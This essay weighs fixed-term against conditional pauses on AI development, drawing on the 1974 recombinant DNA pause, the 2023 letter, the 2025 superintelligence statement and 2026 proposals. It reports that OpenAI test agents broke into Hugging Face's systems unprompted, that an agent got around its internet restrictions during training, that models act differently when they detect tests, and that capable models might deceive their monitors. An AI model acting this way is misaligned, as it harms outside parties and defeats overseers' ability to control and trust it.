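No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Google was training Gemini, and Epoch AI later estimated that its largest version took more computation to train than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, launched his own AI company in July. That month, seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release.

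By late September, however, no company had released a model clearly better than GPT-4, so someone who looked only at products might have thought the pause had happened. Six months is short compared with the time it takes to train and test a frontier model. At METR's slower growth rate, the task time horizon would have grown only from 3.5 minutes to just under seven in that time.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He compares studying the safety of the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. This is a good argument about technical research, but it is weaker against the letter's other aim, since governments could have hired inspectors and written reporting rules without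 a dangerous model to study.

### A ban with two conditions and no date

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried a different approach, with a new statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

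The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates, and the institute's website later showed 134,015. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not another temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

Because the ban has no end date, nobody has to guess whether safety research will take two years or 30. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree, how to measure public support or who would decide. It also bans a kind of system that nobody can identify in advance. A developer knows beforehand whether training a model will take more than 10^26 operations, but not whether the model will be superintelligent. To enforce the ban, a government would have to stop development at an earlier point it could measure, and would then face the same problem of outdated thresholds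 as the EU.

### How biologists loosened their own pause

A conditional pause has worked before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

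In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976.

Researchers then tested some of the feared events. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into a common laboratory bacterium and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 as such results came in, and most experiments soon needed little special containment. The good outcome doesn't prove that the pause was necessary. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake.

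The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, set a fixed term instead. In July 1976 its council banned the riskier experiments for three months while a panel of residents considered whether the NIH rules were strict enough. The panel needed longer, so the council extended the ban. It lifted the ban in February 1977, after the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions. By then the Harvard biologist Tom Maniatis had moved his work elsewhere, partly because of the dispute.

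AI developers would find it much harder to copy Asilomar. The NIH paid for much of the American research on recombinant DNA and could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules. Few companies had money at stake in 1974, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each earn tens of billions of dollars a year from the technology whose development they would have to pause. AI models also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, a problem biologists did not face when they tested whether a weakened bacterium survived in a mouse.

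The biologists also had the advantage that they could learn about the hazards during their pause, from permitted experiments on existing organisms. People who want to pause AI mostly fear systems that nobody has built, and research on today's models may not reveal how those systems would behave.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

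*AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 people working at leading AI companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories thought the world might need "the option to buy time" and lacked the tools to slow all the leading developers together, according to the text that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for a slowdown, but its request was more limited, since someone who thinks a slowdown is premature could still want the means to carry one out.

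The companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in some training of its latest models. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

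On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. This incident came less than a month after the August pauses ended, so those pauses had evidently not solved the problem, although OpenAI did detect the agent and stop the run.

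Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted developers to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

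To support his case, he forecast that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027. He forecast only what agents could do, so he could still be right if no takeover happened in 2027. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 16% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, which suggests that most of them expected such a disaster later or not at all.

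Altman agreed that developers should slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes the American alternative, in which developers voluntarily let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. That might catch a dangerous model before the public can use it, but the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

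Voters seem more worried about AI than their president is. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Slightly fewer than half considered competition with China highly important. A slowdown therefore looks politically possible, though people who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose a ban once they hear its drawbacks.

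*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in early October favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the 54.9% who favoured slowing or halting might not reflect a majority of all AI researchers.

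The respondents also disagreed about the biggest risk of the next ten years, with 37.9% choosing misuse by people and only 20.4% choosing AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend. A pause in training gives researchers time to work on preventing unintended goals, but criminals could go on misusing the models that already exist.

### The trouble with a fixed term

Nobody knows how long it will take to make advanced AI safe, so any fixed term is partly arbitrary. Suppose the necessary research could take anything up to five years, with every length equally likely. A one-year pause would then have an 80% chance of ending too early. A four-year pause would cut that chance to 20%, but it would last an average of 1.6 years longer than necessary. During that extra time, patients might be waiting for a drug that better AI could have helped to discover.

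The value of a one-year pause also depends on how fast AI is advancing, because the pause would postpone far more progress at METR's fast growth rate than at its slow one. Legislators therefore need a forecast to choose a sensible term, though an error of a few months would matter less than in a ten-year projection.

Some progress would continue during the pause. Companies would still buy chips, and researchers could look for better methods in small experiments. If developers could use all of that progress as soon as the pause ended, the real delay would be:

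delay = length of pause × (1 − share of normal progress that continues)

If progress continued at half its normal rate during a 12-month pause, the pause would delay the next dangerous capability by only six months, and developers would advance unusually quickly when it ended. Safety researchers would still have had a full year to study existing models.

The most serious objection to a pause is that rivals would continue development. A developer with a six-month lead that stops alone for a year ends up six months behind. If its rivals are less careful, the pause could increase the danger. In 1977 Maniatis only had to move to another American laboratory to continue his work, but a pause across the United States could move the leading AI research to China.

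CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors could count missiles, but a developer can train a model in a data centre that looks like any other. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. For this plan to answer the objection that a rival would pull ahead during a pause, each government must believe it could detect cheating before the other gained a decisive lead.

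A pause that binds every company in one country has a different drawback, which is that it could favor the leading developers. If they help write the limits, they may choose ones that suit themselves. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told TVW that he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. An agreement that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leaders' advantage, whereas the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have helped smaller rivals, who could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4.

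### Who decides that a condition has been met

A fixed end date has the advantage that nobody can dispute when it arrives. Each side knows what it is giving up, so a rival may be more willing to accept a six-month pause than a ban that foreign scientists could prolong indefinitely. Inspectors would still have to check that developers had stopped, but they would not have to judge whether AI had become safe.

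A fixed term and a condition also place the burden of proof on different people. When a fixed term runs out, development resumes unless someone makes the case for an extension, whereas a condition keeps the ban in place until someone makes the case for lifting it. A condition is better if resuming too early could be fatal, and a fixed term is better if the danger is small and the benefits of AI are large. Which one people prefer therefore depends heavily on their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, which forecasters cannot agree on.

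The table compares how some of these pauses were supposed to end.

| Pause or proposal | When it would end | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | When scientists understood or could contain the hazards | Scientists, then the NIH |
| Cambridge, 1976 | After three months, later extended | The city council |
| Open letter, 2023 | After at least six months | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody named |
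| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | OpenAI |

The statement's conditions could keep a ban in place indefinitely. If "broad consensus" required nine in ten scientists to agree, a small minority could block development even after the problem was solved. In the Cybernews survey, 29.1% of researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative. Supporters of the ban could reply that this much doubt is a good reason not to proceed, just as airlines would not fly an aircraft that three in ten engineers expected to do more harm than good.

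Conditions that a company sets for itself are weak because the company can change them. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race, this exception could prevent a pause just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

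This is strong evidence that a company can drop a voluntary condition under competitive pressure, but weaker evidence against a condition that binds everyone. If a law made Anthropic's rivals pause too, Anthropic would have much less reason to weaken the rule. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer, even though it had dropped the promise. A company may pause without a prior commitment after an alarming incident, but outsiders can't rely on that.

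The same difficulty affects if-then commitments, which impose a duty once a model reaches a stated capability. A pause also requires someone to define the safeguard that would let development resume, and an outsider can't check a standard as vague as "confident".

### Limits tied to a measurement

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more precise condition. Developers would agree on a limit to their models' capability and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

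perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave that piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they can notice when a model is approaching the limit. Independent evaluators could also measure it on text that the developer had never seen. But reinforcement learning and more time to reason can each make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki also wanted to use "other measurements", which would have to cover much of the recent progress in AI.

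Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki called for limits but did not say what the first one should be or when it might take effect. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, so developers might have only months to agree on limits. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman linked the proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and other executives had signed with Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke a limit agreed under it would face no legal penalty.

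Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*, a Ukrainian summary of an Axios investigation, reports that some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic would go further and halt the training of new frontier models entirely. They fear that much more capable models could deceive the people monitoring them. If these researchers are right, developers would have to reach Pachocki's milestone before building such models, because they could not trust the monitoring results afterwards.

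Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he left that judgment to the company. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had asserted, without really arguing for it, that careful work could make the risks very small.

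In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. The pause is meant to gain time and to persuade China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

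This plan would let the pause end if rivals refuse to cooperate, a provision the 2025 statement lacks. But American officials would have to decide when talks had failed, and companies eager to resume would press them to decide early. A fixed date for reviewing the talks would make it harder to abandon them after a few weeks. It would also give China a reason to delay, since its government would know how long American developers planned to pause.
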